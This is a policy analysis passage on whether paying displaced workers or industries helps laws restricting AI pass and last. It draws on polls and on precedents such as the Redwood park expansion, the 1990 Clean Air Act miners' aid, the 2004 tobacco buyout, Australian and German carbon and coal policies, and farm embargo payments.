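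Bolet and colleagues credit the unions for much of the gain, based on further statistical tests and interviews with eleven participants and observers. The unions held local assemblies during and after the talks to explain the deal. Regional newspapers in the mining areas carried about five times as many articles on the subject as national papers. The negotiators knew which mines would close and who worked there, so they could bargain with the people who would lose out. Nobody could identify the workers AI will displace in the same way, although unions could negotiate for whole occupations.

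The restriction has also taken effect. Coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3 per cent in 2018 to 2.8 per cent in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*. Emissions rules and cheaper renewable power probably contributed to the fall.

### What people want done about AI

American voters favour AI rules even without compensation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 78 per cent chose mandatory safety standards for advanced AI and 8 per cent chose no regulation. The institute campaigns for such rules, and its wording probably raised support for them, since the question said the standards would prevent AI from creating bioweapons and the alternative would leave all responsibility with users. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight ways of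 asking about it. Export controls on AI hardware and software had the support of 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion in seven countries, found no difference in support for AI regulation between occupations, and no effect of political ideology. People who saw AI as a high risk, or knew more about it, were more supportive.

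Help for workers is popular too. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians judged scenarios where AI or offshoring changed the economy. Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* reported that retraining was the most popular response among supporters of every party, followed by regulation and then a stronger safety net. In July 2026 Data for Progress, a left-leaning pollster, found that 74 per cent of American voters would support a tax on AI companies to pay for retraining displaced workers. Support was 70 per cent if the tax funded longer or larger unemployment benefits and 59 per cent if it funded a universal basic income. In Britain, a King's College London study found strong support for tighter regulation and state-backed retraining, according to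 Horton (2026), in *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*.

Pollsters asked about the rule and the aid separately, so the results can't show how much support a bundle would add. If 78 per cent of voters already support a rule, a worker fund can win over at most the other 22 per cent, and some of those will dislike the fund as well. Even at the lowest figure, 59 per cent, most voters support the rule without compensation.

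A bundle might still help if fear of job losses were the main reason people wanted AI rules, but the evidence for that is mixed. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) showed people news about technology's effects on either routine or white-collar work. On average, the news changed their views on regulation only modestly, although people who knew more about technology responded strongly. Menon and Zhang gave people different forecasts of when AI would take over human work. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, only the most distant date, 2060, significantly increased their worry about losing jobs.

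Showing workers a threat to their own jobs has a clearer effect. In a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, workers who watched a video of a language model doing their most frequent task became more supportive of AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not of traditional redistribution. If other workers react the same way, those who feel most threatened will want limits on AI more than they want aid.

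Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested political messages instead. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and randomly showed most of them a fictitious politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation. Among people who saw no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, raised that share by 6.7 points. But all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for constraints on technology companies, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. People in this study did not seem to treat aid as a substitute for restriction, unlike those in the counties Kim and Pelc studied. The effects on policy preferences had disappeared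 in a smaller follow-up survey two months later.

Worker aid may also fail to attract the voters whom sponsors of AI restrictions want to reach. Magistro's team found two broad groups. People who expect AI to improve workers' skills and create jobs tend to favour retraining and social insurance, and they lean liberal. People who expect AI to replace workers tend to favour taxes on automation and limits on immigration, and they lean conservative. So conservatives who fear AI might respond better to a tax on companies that replace workers than to a training fund, though Magistro said opinions were still changing. In Western Europe, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* found that people in jobs more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution.

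Voters might also react to a concession to the industry, such as preempting state AI laws. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16 per cent of voters wanted to bar states entirely from regulating AI, and another half would let states act until Congress passed federal rules. About two-thirds of voters might therefore accept a bill that replaced state laws with strict federal standards, but many of them would probably reject one with weak standards.

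### Why polls may not move a legislator

Surveys can overstate how many people will act on their views. Battiston and colleagues asked participants whether they would sign one of three petitions about AI on Change.org and, at the end of the survey, gave them a link to the one they had chosen. Almost 43 per cent said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent of the sample did. The gap partly reflects the effort of leaving the survey and signing in public. Three per cent of American adults would be several million people, but most of them would never receive such a link.

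People's answers also change once opponents start to campaign. Bolet and colleagues note that surveys about hypothetical climate policies may overstate support for real ones, which face advertising and attacks by industry. Marshall and colleagues removed party labels from their questions. With a real AI bill, voters would hear which party proposed the worker fund and how much it cost, and some would judge it on that basis.

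Legislators may misread public opinion even when it is stable. Bergquist (2019), in *Voter Attitudes and Climate Policy*, told legislators that representatives underestimate public support for climate policy. If the same is true of AI, a poll could correct their mistaken belief, but to be swayed they would also have to think that voters care enough to act on their opinions.

Where voters live also matters. In Ontario, people near new wind turbines voted against the provincial government that had supported the turbines, and the government weakened its policy although a large majority of the province approved of it. In the United States, a data centre or chip plant may give one district a strong reason to oppose an AI rule, while the paralegals, translators and programmers who might want protection live all over the country. Few representatives will have enough of these workers in their districts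 to fear losing an election over the issue.

Organisations can partly make up for that dispersion. The Spanish unions explained the compensation to their members and gave the government a reason to expect votes in return. A worker fund in an AI bill could help in the same way if it persuaded unions to campaign for the rule as well as the money. American unions would first have to believe the money would arrive, and their experience with TAA gives them reason to doubt it.

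## Environmental and health restrictions that came with payments

Spain's coal agreement is a closer precedent for an AI safety rule than trade aid is, because it paid people whom a restriction had harmed. Legislators in the United States, Australia and Germany have also combined payments with similar restrictions, or tried to. Five of these attempts are old enough to show whom the law harmed, who got the money, whether the payment won votes, whether the money arrived, and whether the rule or the payment lasted longer.

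### Redwood National Park, 1978

Congress created Redwood National Park in northern California in 1968 but left much of the land upstream to timber companies. Their logging sent sediment down Redwood Creek towards the old trees the park was meant to protect. In 1978 Congress added 48,000 acres, nearly doubling the park, and ended commercial logging there. Three companies owned about 93 per cent of the new land. Timber employed about 17 per cent of workers in Humboldt County and 25 per cent in neighbouring Del Norte.

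Representative Phillip Burton of San Francisco had introduced expansion bills in several Congresses, but they stalled because unions, timber companies and local governments opposed them. *Watershed Restoration, Jobs-in-the-Woods, and Community Assistance* (DeForest 1999) traces the compromise to Claire Dedrick, California's resources secretary, who proposed a single package to buy the land, repair the logged hillsides and provide jobs. Burton adopted the idea. The final act also paid displaced loggers and mill workers through the Redwood Employee Protection Program (REPP), which won the support of national unions. As the bill gained support, the timber industry relaxed its opposition and tried to shape the text instead. The House passed the act by 328 to 60 and the Senate by 63 to 26.

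An executive at Simpson Timber, one of the three companies, later called REPP "an expensive new entitlement program to defuse the opposition of labor". The description is hostile, but REPP probably was a side payment to labor. Burton also had advantages unrelated to the aid. The committee chairman who had scaled back the original park bill had left Congress, President Carter supported the expansion, and Burton now ran the responsible subcommittee, where he refused to move other bills first. The margins were wide enough that the act could probably have passed with less generous aid.

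Carter signed it, but he thought the government should treat equally all workers who lost their jobs through no fault of their own. He warned that his signature did not endorse special benefits in later laws.

REPP was much more generous than TAA, which in 1980 paid 70 per cent of a worker's average gross wage, normally for up to a year. REPP replaced full take-home pay until September 1984, or until age 65 for workers who had reached 60 by then. Workers could instead take a lump sum worth up to 72 weeks of benefits. REPP reduced benefits by the full amount of earnings in the timber industry, but by only half of earnings elsewhere. A mill worker who had taken home $300 a week and found a $200 job in a shop could therefore keep about $200 in benefits, for a total of about $400 a week. This rewarded people for leaving the industry, but also made losing a timber job attractive.

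Ahart (1980), in *Unemployment Compensation, Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance*, told a House subcommittee that the law "conclusively presumed" that the park had caused any layoff of a covered redwood worker between May 1977 and September 1980. Unlike applicants for trade aid in the 1960s, these workers did not have to prove why they lost work, so people who lost work because of bad weather or routine maintenance also qualified.

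The programme cost far more than Congress had planned. Five forecasts from 1977 and early 1978 predicted a direct loss of about 700 to 1,300 jobs, and Congress authorized $25 million for the workers. *Dislocated Workers* (1993), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that almost 6,000 people applied and that by December 1988 the programme had spent about $104 million on 3,500 of them, roughly $30,000 each. GAO had estimated in 1980 that at least 30 per cent of those who qualified had been laid off for reasons unrelated to the park. If that share held throughout, the other 2,450 or so recipients would still be nearly twice the highest forecast. A national housing slump in the early 1980s explains some of the excess, because many timber workers would have lost their jobs even without a larger park.

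Some workers also asked to be laid off. Workers normally use their seniority to avoid layoffs, but one employer told GAO that 46 of its 47 workers aged 55 or over had requested one. Six of the seven employers that GAO contacted gave similar examples. Union representatives generally denied that the benefits had made anyone less willing to work.

Officials had little power to tighten the rules, and the law told the Labor Department to adopt whichever reasonable reading most favoured employees. Even so, many workers had to sue. The department refused benefits to five people who lost their jobs in 1980 at a plant that turned rough lumber into saleable boards, because it did not count the work as wood processing. A federal appeals court ruled for them in *Bennett v. Donovan* (Reinhardt, 1984). Two years later Schroeder, a judge on the same court, described another claim as one of many such appeals.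 Businesses outside the timber industry sometimes could not qualify, even when the park had badly damaged their trade.

The cash reached workers more reliably than the other help. The Labor Department took 14 months to issue its retraining rules. By then colleges had put off planning courses and officials had lost touch with many of the workers. Only 432 recipients enrolled, though about 95 per cent of them finished. Planners had also expected displaced loggers to repair the hillsides, but park scientists found that bulldozers did the work better and more cheaply than hand crews. From 1978 to 1984, affected workers filled no more than 13 park positions in any year.

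The landowners received by far the most money, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. They disputed the government's valuation of the timber in court, and with interest the land eventually cost about $1 billion, nearly ten times what REPP cost. A safety rule that regulated AI developers without taking their property would not normally entitle them to similar payments.

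Redwood National Park has kept its larger boundaries. The workers' benefits ended in 1984 for all but the older workers, and they gave the Redwood Employee Protection Program (REPP) a poor reputation. When President Clinton proposed aid for timber workers in the Pacific Northwest in 1993, Republican leaders in the House asked GAO to review the Redwood program. GAO advised Congress to tie benefits closely to training.

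### Clean air and the coal miners, 1990

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required power plants to cut emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. For many plants, the cheapest way to do this was to switch to low-sulphur coal, which threatened the jobs of miners in West Virginia, Illinois and other states that produced high-sulphur coal. Estimates of the job losses varied. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Kills Obstacle to Clean Air Bill Passage* (1990) gave a figure of 3,000 to 5,000 miners, while the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that up to 15,000 mining jobs could disappear by 2000, according to the Bangor Daily News.

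Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a former Senate majority leader, wanted special benefits for those miners. In early March his request for $700 million threatened to break up an agreement on the bill between Senate leaders and the White House, as the Roanoke Times' *Aid to Coal Miners Snags Clean-Air Bill* (1990) reported. By the time the Senate voted on March 29, he had reduced it to $500 million. His amendment offered miners up to three years of unemployment and retraining benefits, and other affected workers up to one year of smaller benefits. Depending on the forecast, the whole sum would have come to $100,000 each for 5,000 miners or about $33,000 each for 15,000.

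The Senate rejected Byrd's amendment by 50 to 49. President Bush had threatened to veto the bill over the cost, and the leaders of both parties, who had negotiated the main bill, lobbied against the amendment. Senator Joseph Biden of Delaware changed his vote during the roll call after the White House chief of staff told him by telephone that Bush would certainly veto the bill. One senator who might have changed the result was on a delayed flight. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, argued that "a lost job is a lost job" and that miners deserved no better treatment than a shop worker who lost a job because miners had stopped spending.

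In June 2015, House Democrats who supported worker aid voted it down to stop a trade bill. In 1990, at least one senator gave up worker aid to save the main bill. A side payment needs the support of everyone who can block the law, and in 1990 the president's objection to the payment was a greater threat to the bill than the coal states' senators were.

Five days later the Senate passed the bill without Byrd's aid amendment, by 89 to 11. The opponents listed in ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55* include both senators from West Virginia and both from Illinois. The amendment might have won over those four, but the bill did not need their votes, and adding the amendment would have risked a presidential veto.

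The House then ignored the same veto threat. It voted 274 to 146 to add $250 million for displaced miners and plant workers (Oil & Gas Journal, *Watching Washington Clean Air Bill Advances*) and passed its bill 401 to 21 on May 23 (Voteview, *101st Congress > House > Vote 495*). The White House welcomed the bill but still opposed the worker aid, according to a statement held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library. House and Senate negotiators kept the $250 million, and Bush signed the act in November. Either the veto threat had been partly a bluff, or Bush was willing to accept half the money in a different form.

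Byrd had wanted a separate benefit for miners. The final law instead authorized $250 million over five years for a programme called Clean Air Employment Transition Assistance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Delivery of Dislocated Worker Services Through National Reserve Account Funds* lists it as one of several uses of a reserve fund in the general job training law. The programme paid mainly for retraining and offered income support to help people complete it. Because Congress only authorized the money, the programme depended on yearly appropriations.

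Congress gave power companies more than it gave the miners. The act gave existing plants nearly all their emission permits free. It also set aside 3.5 million bonus permits, mostly for plants that installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke and so let a plant keep burning high-sulphur coal. At $150 each, roughly the price when trading began, the bonus permits were worth about $525 million, twice the value of the workers' programme. They also protected some mining jobs, and this probably helped the miners who kept those jobs more than a retraining grant would have.

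The limits on sulphur dioxide outlasted the aid. Congress had authorized the aid programme for only five years, and in 1998 it replaced the job training law that contained the programme.

### The tobacco buyout, 2004

Since the 1930s the federal government had supported tobacco prices by limiting how much each farm could sell. Each limit, or quota, was a valuable right that its owner could rent out, and many owners no longer farmed. By 2004 falling demand had shrunk the quotas, and many owners and growers wanted the government to buy them out. Health campaigners wanted Congress to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that the agency had none.

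In July 2004 the Senate voted 78 to 15 for a tax bill to give the FDA authority over tobacco and pay $12 billion over ten years, at the industry's expense, to end the quotas (California Healthline, *House Conferees Reject Provision in Corporate Tax Bill*). Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, a tobacco state, had little enthusiasm for FDA regulation but said that "these two issues needed to be married" to get either through the Senate (Fox News, 2015). Mike DeWine of Ohio, who sponsored the regulation, told Convenience Store News that Congress would separate them "over my dead body" (*Committee to Debate FDA Regulation of Tobacco Today*).

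The payment compensated people for the end of the tobacco quotas, not for FDA regulation, which would have mainly burdened cigarette companies. Growers stood to lose some sales if the rules reduced smoking, but they wanted the buyout from Congress, and their senators accepted regulation in exchange. The deal was therefore a trade of votes between tobacco states and health campaigners, and it was fragile because it would last only as long as each side needed the other.

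The House had passed a tax bill with a taxpayer-financed buyout and no regulation, so the growers' representatives could get a buyout without accepting regulation. On October 6, negotiators from the two chambers rejected the Senate's FDA provision but kept a buyout, according to *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Feder 2004). Senator John McCain called the result a sellout and said that the bill "would not have passed the United States Senate without the FDA provision", the Sun Journal reported. DeWine and Edward Kennedy had threatened a filibuster, but the tax bill contained about $140 billion of other provisions, and senators could not amend the negotiated text. The Senate passed the bill 69 to 17.

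The Senate also passed the regulation as a separate bill by unanimous consent, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA tobacco regulation burns out*. No senator needed to object because the House was not going to act on the bill, which died when that Congress ended.

The payments went out with almost no trouble. The law paid quota owners $7 and active growers $3 for each pound of quota, in ten yearly instalments that ended in 2014. Owners who grew their own quota received both payments. The Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* describes the owners' share as compensation for a lost asset and the growers' share as help with the transition. Farm labourers and cigarette factory workers received nothing. The Agriculture Department already had records of who held and grew the quotas, so it did not have to establish why anybody had lost income. Levies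 on tobacco companies covered the cost of about $10 billion, so the programme did not depend on yearly appropriations. The companies also gained, because ending the quotas made American leaf cheaper.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco products in June 2009, by votes of 79 to 17 in the Senate and 307 to 97 in the House. The act gave growers no money but barred the agency from regulating tobacco farms, a small concession by the sponsors. Both senators from North Carolina still voted against it.

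After the buyout passed in 2004, health campaigners could no longer offer it in exchange for regulation, but Congress still passed the regulation in 2009. The buyout may have helped indirectly by shrinking the farm lobby. The number of American farms growing tobacco fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to about 16,000 in 2007. But the 2008 elections had also given campaigners a friendlier Congress and president, and Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, supported the regulation.

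### Australia's carbon price, 2012 to 2014

Julia Gillard's Labor government in Australia charged several hundred large emitters A$23 for each tonne of carbon dioxide from July 2012. Most of the burden would reach households through higher electricity prices, and the government used more than half of the revenue to compensate them. It raised the income at which people start paying tax from A$6,000 to A$18,200, and increased pensions, benefits and family payments. The Treasury expected the average household to pay A$9.90 more a week and receive A$10.10 in compensation.

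Exporters that used a lot of energy also received most of their permits free. The government promised the dirtiest coal power stations about A$5.5 billion in cash and free permits over several years, including A$1 billion in cash before the charge began. It also planned to pay some of those stations to close, but could not agree on a price with their owners and gave up in September 2012.

The compensation did not win over the opposition in Parliament. The lower house passed the law in October 2011 by 74 to 72, with support from a Green and several independents. Every member of the conservative Coalition who voted opposed it. Australian parties vote as blocs, so the government could not trade benefits for individual members' votes, as American leaders do. Its household payments could build support only among voters, many of whom had heard Gillard promise before the 2010 election that there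 would be no carbon tax.

Tony Abbott, who led the Coalition, campaigned in 2013 to abolish the carbon price but keep the tax cuts and pension increases that compensated voters for it. He won, and Parliament repealed the carbon price in July 2014. The higher tax threshold and the pension supplement stayed, although the supplement was renamed the Energy Supplement and a later government closed it to some new claimants. A second tax cut, which Labor had postponed, never took effect. The free permits for industry ended with the scheme, but the coal generators kept the cash they had already received.

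In the trade models, the winners keep the reform and stop paying the losers. Here the payments continued after the reform ended, because the recipients were a majority of voters and ending the payments would have meant raising taxes on millions of people. The government lost more than A$6 billion a year in revenue and kept most of the spending. Displaced workers would rarely have such protection, and their aid is a visible item in the budget.

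Abbott's government designed a replacement that set weak emissions ceilings for large industrial sites from 2016. In 2023 a Labor government changed the rules so that the ceilings fall every year. It set up funds to help industry adapt but did not offer another round of tax cuts.

### Germany's coal exit

Germany negotiated payments to its coal regions before it wrote the law ending coal power. In 2018 the government appointed a commission that included unions, power companies, environmental groups and people from the mining regions. In January 2019 all but one of its 28 voting members recommended ending coal power by 2038 at the latest and spending €40 billion on the regions. Parliament passed two laws on July 3, 2020, one setting out the closures and the other funding the regions.

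| Recipient | Maximum payment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coal regions, through the states | €14 billion | Local investment until 2038 |
| Coal regions, through federal projects | €26 billion | Railways, roads, research centres, government offices |
| Lignite companies RWE and LEAG | €4.35 billion | Early closure of mines and power stations |
| Older coal workers | About €5 billion | Income until they can draw a pension |

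Germany's mines for lignite, a soft brown coal, directly employed about 20,000 people. The regional money came to about €2 million per job, compared with about €149,000 in Spain, though the German money had to support whole regions for nearly two decades. Workers aged at least 58 who lose their jobs because of the coal exit can receive monthly payments for up to five years until they retire. This suits an ageing workforce and an 18-year closure, because companies can shrink mostly through retirement. It would work much less well for people in their thirties who are suddenly laid off by a software company.

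The payments probably made the coal exit possible, or at least much less bitter. The government needed the coal states' cooperation, and their premiers had made clear that they expected money in return. Two of the premiers, in Brandenburg and Saxony, faced state elections in September 2019. But the governing coalition had its own majority, and no comparable bill without the payments ever came to a vote, so the exit might have passed without them.

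Delivery has been slow in places. The scheme for older workers has operated since 2020, but the companies' compensation needed European Commission approval under state aid rules, and the Commission did not approve RWE's €2.6 billion until December 2023. The regional money has produced some visible results. In January 2024 Deutsche Bahn, the state railway, opened a train maintenance works in Cottbus, in the eastern mining region of Lusatia, where it planned to employ 1,200 people. Other projects will take years, and some of the new jobs go to engineers and researchers from elsewhere.

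Both the coal exit and the payments have survived two changes of government. In 2022 RWE agreed to stop burning lignite in the Rhineland by 2030, eight years early, although the government also brought some coal plants back temporarily to save gas after Russia invaded Ukraine. The coalition that Friedrich Merz formed in May 2025 kept 2038 as the final date and tied the pace of closures to how quickly new gas plants are built. The exit law called for a review in August 2026 of whether plants due to close after 2030 could close up to three years earlier. Under the law, the states receive their share of the regional money in three stages, the first of which is worth up to €5.5 billion and ends at the close of 2026.

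The law may have lasted partly because coal power was already becoming less profitable, which makes a restriction easier to keep. Coal supplied about 35 per cent of German electricity in 2018 and a little over a fifth in 2024, mainly because wind and solar power grew and the European carbon price rose. Restrictions on AI would lack this advantage because the industry is growing fast.

The payments have not obviously won over voters in Lusatia. The Alternative for Germany party, which opposes the coal exit, won the region's constituencies in February 2025, but it also won nearly everywhere else in eastern Germany outside Berlin. In Spain, the governing party gained votes in mining towns, but only a few months after the deal.

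### How the cases compare

| Case | Harmed by the rule | Paid | Did the payment win votes? | Was it delivered? | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood park, 1978 | Timber companies, loggers, mill workers | The same groups | Probably won over the unions | Cash yes, at four times the planned cost; little retraining | The park; benefits mostly ended in 1984 |
| Clean Air Act, 1990 | Power companies, high-sulphur coal miners | Companies through permits; workers through retraining | Byrd's version nearly cost the bill its signature | In part, subject to yearly funding | The rule |
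| Tobacco, 2004 | Cigarette companies, and growers slightly | Quota owners and growers | Yes in the Senate, but the rule was dropped | Yes, over ten years | The payment, until 2014; the rule came in 2009 |
| Australia, 2012 | Emitters, and households through prices | Households and industry | No sign of it | Yes | Most household payments; the carbon price ended in 2014 |
| Germany, 2020 | Coal companies, workers and regions | The same groups | Probably won over the coal states | Partly, and still under way | Both, so far |

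The payments won the most support where they went to organised people whom the rule would harm, as in the redwood counties and the German coal regions. Those workers and companies could be identified before the vote and had unions or state governments to bargain for them. Tobacco growers were just as easy to identify, but their payment compensated them for something other than the rule it was meant to help pass. An AI bill with a fund for displaced workers would be more like the tobacco deal than the German one, and negotiators could just as easily separate the fund from the restrictions.

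Five cases can't establish how often this happens. They are well known partly because the payments were large or the bargains dramatic, so they are weak evidence about the many forgotten restrictions. All five included some kind of payment, so there is no comparison group of similar laws without one. A fair test would also need restrictions that failed because nobody offered compensation, and Burton's early redwood bills are the only ones here that might qualify. The Australian and German laws are a poor guide to winning over individual senators because they passed in parliaments where parties vote together.

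Many restrictions have passed without paying displaced workers. When Congress created the original redwood park in 1968, it provided money for the landowners, but a local official told GAO that the area had no assistance programme. Taxable sales there fell more sharply than after the park's 1978 expansion and recovered faster, although the timber market affected both periods. The Clean Air Act of 1970 was much broader than earlier clean air laws, and the Senate passed it 73 to 0 with no fund for workers. Britain closed its last coal power station in September 2024 without a national package like Germany's, but by then it had few coal workers left to compensate.

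Some of these laws passed easily because nobody yet knew whom they would hurt. The Senate approved the Endangered Species Act by 92 to 0 in 1973. Around 1990, lawsuits under several environmental laws sought to protect the northern spotted owl, a threatened bird that lives in old forests, and judges blocked timber sales across federal land in the Pacific Northwest. By then, Congress had no pending vote that loggers could use to bargain for compensation. President Clinton offered the region help as part of a wider forest plan in 1993. By DeForest's figures, federal spending there was about $560 million from 1994 to 1996, covering restoration, businesses and local communities as well as workers. The courts had stopped much of the logging several years earlier.

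## Payments made alongside export restrictions

Loggers and miners lost work when governments restricted their industries at home, whereas export controls cut producers off from foreign customers. The United States has repeatedly paid farmers who lost foreign customers because of its own policies, but it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 without paying anyone for the lost business.

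### The grain embargo of 1980

On January 4, 1980, President Carter responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by stopping most grain sales to the Soviet Union. He honoured an agreement to supply 8 million tonnes of wheat and corn a year, but exporters could not deliver about 18 million tonnes of corn, wheat and soybean products that they had contracted to sell. Carter used an existing export law and needed no vote in Congress, but he still ordered the Agriculture Department to shield farmers from the effects. The Iowa caucuses, the first contest for his party's presidential nomination, were 17 days away.

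The stranded grain threatened to push down domestic prices, so the department turned to the Commodity Credit Corporation, a government-owned body that finances farm programmes. GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting The Impact Of The Soviet Grain* (1981) reports that the corporation took over 202 export contracts worth about $2.4 billion and resold them, mostly to the same exporters, for about $2.1 billion. It also agreed to later delivery dates, at a cost of about $163 million. The provisional loss was about $475 million.

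GAO found little documentation that the exporters needed this help. Some may have profited from the embargo. For example, if the embargo lowered the price of corn by $5 a tonne, an exporter who had agreed to sell 100,000 tonnes to another country but had not yet bought the corn would have gained $500,000. The corporation made deductions for exporters who had not yet bought the grain for their Soviet contracts, but it ignored gains on sales to other countries.

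The corporation also spent about $978 million on wheat and corn from farmers and local grain elevators, through 43,929 contracts. It paid well above market prices, and bought some low-quality grain and some types of wheat that the embargo did not affect. The whole effort took almost six months.

The payments did not keep the embargo in place. Ronald Reagan promised during the 1980 campaign to end it, and he did so on April 24, 1981, less than 16 months after it began. By then the Soviet Union had replaced much of the missing grain with supplies from other countries. The economist Alex McCalla told Agri-Pulse that the embargo "probably helped U.S. farmers" in the medium term, because the government raised price supports and bought so much grain. Many farmers still wanted it lifted. The U.S. International Trade Commission (USITC) found that people in the grain business blamed the embargo for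 lasting damage to exports and to the country's reputation as a reliable supplier, which a one-time payment could not address.

### Clauses that make an embargo expensive

Congress later wrote compensation for future export restrictions into farm law. Under the U.S. Code's *Agricultural embargo protection* section, enacted in 1990, the Agriculture Secretary "shall compensate producers" of a crop if the government restricts its export to a country for reasons of national security or foreign policy. The duty applies only if the country accounted for more than 3 per cent of American export sales of that crop in the previous year. It does not apply if the government stops all exports to the country, so a president can avoid it by imposing a wider embargo.

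The formula is generous because, for the main crops, it pays the gap between the market price and the parity price, a benchmark based on farmers' purchasing power before the First World War that is usually far above the market price. Suppose a farm's official record is 100 acres of corn at 150 bushels an acre, an embargo lowers the market price from $4.50 to $4, and parity is $12. The government would owe the farmer $120,000 for a loss of about $7,500. Farm laws since 1996 have suspended many of the older price supports that the formula relies on, so it is unclear how it would work today.

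The U.S. Code's *Trade compensation and assistance programs* section, added in 1996, covers embargoes that the United States imposes alone. If no other country with an agricultural interest joins within 90 days, the Secretary of Agriculture must either pay producers for the estimated fall in price or spend money on export promotion or food aid to developing countries, whichever is likely to help producers more. The second option requires spending 90 per cent of the average yearly value of farm exports to the embargoed country. If that country bought $10 billion a year, the Secretary would spend $9 billion a year for up to three years. The section does not apply to trade suspended because of war.

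Both sections draw on the Commodity Credit Corporation, so farmers don't have to wait for Congress to appropriate money. Congress also responded to GAO's criticisms with a companion section of the U.S. Code that requires the corporation to justify any purchase of stranded contracts, estimate what exporters gained as well as lost, and pay close to market prices.

Such clauses protect farmers and also discourage presidents from imposing embargoes, because an embargo would cost the government billions of dollars whether or not it worked. But farmers who are sure of being paid have less reason to fight an embargo. Under the 1990 formula, the deterrent to presidents is probably the stronger effect, because the payments could be many times the farmers' losses.

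No president appears to have triggered either clause, but that is weak evidence that the clauses deter embargoes. The grain embargo had already made embargoes unpopular, and in 2000 Congress required its own approval for most new unilateral sanctions on farm goods.

Supporters of chip controls would have little reason to copy these clauses, and opponents would have more, because requiring payments to chip workers or companies whenever the government tightened a control would make every tightening more expensive.

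### Payments during the tariff war

The embargo clauses don't cover customers lost to foreign retaliation. In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs on imports from China and other countries, and China answered with tariffs on American soybeans, pork and other farm goods. The Agriculture Department paid farmers under the Commodity Credit Corporation's general charter, as Schnepf explains in *Farm Policy* (2019). The administration paid farmers this way again after the new tariffs of 2025, when China stopped buying American soybeans for several months.

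| Announced | Size of package | Direct payments to farmers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $12 billion | About $8.6 billion paid |
| 2019 | Up to $16 billion | About $14.4 billion paid |
| December 2025 | $12 billion | Up to $11 billion planned for growers of row crops such as corn and soybeans |

The 2019 payments went to about 644,000 farming operations and averaged $22,312 each, according to GAO's *USDA Market Facilitation Program* (2020). The department also doubled the payment limit per farm for each of three types of commodity, to $250,000. Delivery was fast and almost complete compared with TAA. The department had announced up to $14.5 billion in direct payments for that year and reported paying $14.495 billion by the end of August 2020, according to *Reviewing the Recent Government Accountability Office Report on MFP 2019* (Coppess, Janzen and colleagues, 2020).

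The US Department of Agriculture's trade-war payments to farmers did not always match its own estimates of their losses. In 2018 corn growers received one cent a bushel and complained. The department changed its method in 2019, and corn farmers then got about $3 billion more than its final estimate of their losses, while soybean, sorghum and cotton farmers got less than theirs, the Star Tribune reported. Corn growers' lobbying may have contributed, though the new method could have favoured them by accident. News From The States found that the programme also lacked checks to ensure that recipients were eligible.

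These payments can't have won votes for the tariffs, because Trump imposed the tariffs without Congress. The payments may have made farm-state members of Congress less inclined to pass a law against them. The tariffs on China lasted much longer than Carter's grain embargo, but Reagan had campaigned against the embargo, while Biden kept most of the tariffs. Nobody can tell how long the tariffs would have lasted if farmers had received nothing.

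### Chip controls by executive rule

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. It tightened the rules a year later. Like Carter, it acted under an existing law, so members of Congress could not demand help for workers in exchange for their vote.

Carter compensated farmers without a vote, so the absence of a vote does not explain why the chip restrictions came without compensation. The contrast is clearest for the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers to comply with earlier limits. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence to export it, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mainly for inventory and orders it could no longer use. The government had bought exporters' stranded contracts in 1980, but it left this loss with Nvidia. In summer 2025 it reversed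 course and agreed to license the chip.

For years both parties supported keeping the best chips from China. Khawam (2026) writes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the Trump administration upended that consensus. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and a Commerce Department rule set the conditions in January 2026.

The department has since tightened its controls on data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls this the first policy response to the scandal that led to Jensen Huang briefly losing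 his job as Nvidia's chief executive. The rule is an interim final rule, a type that can take effect before the public has commented.

### Chip controls in the defence bill

Congress has tried to put chip controls into law through the annual defence bill, which LawAI, a legal research institute, calls one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the bill (Congressional Record, 2025). The Act would have required chip makers to fill American orders before selling to China or other adversaries. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the Senate passed it that October in a package of amendments that leaders considered uncontroversial.

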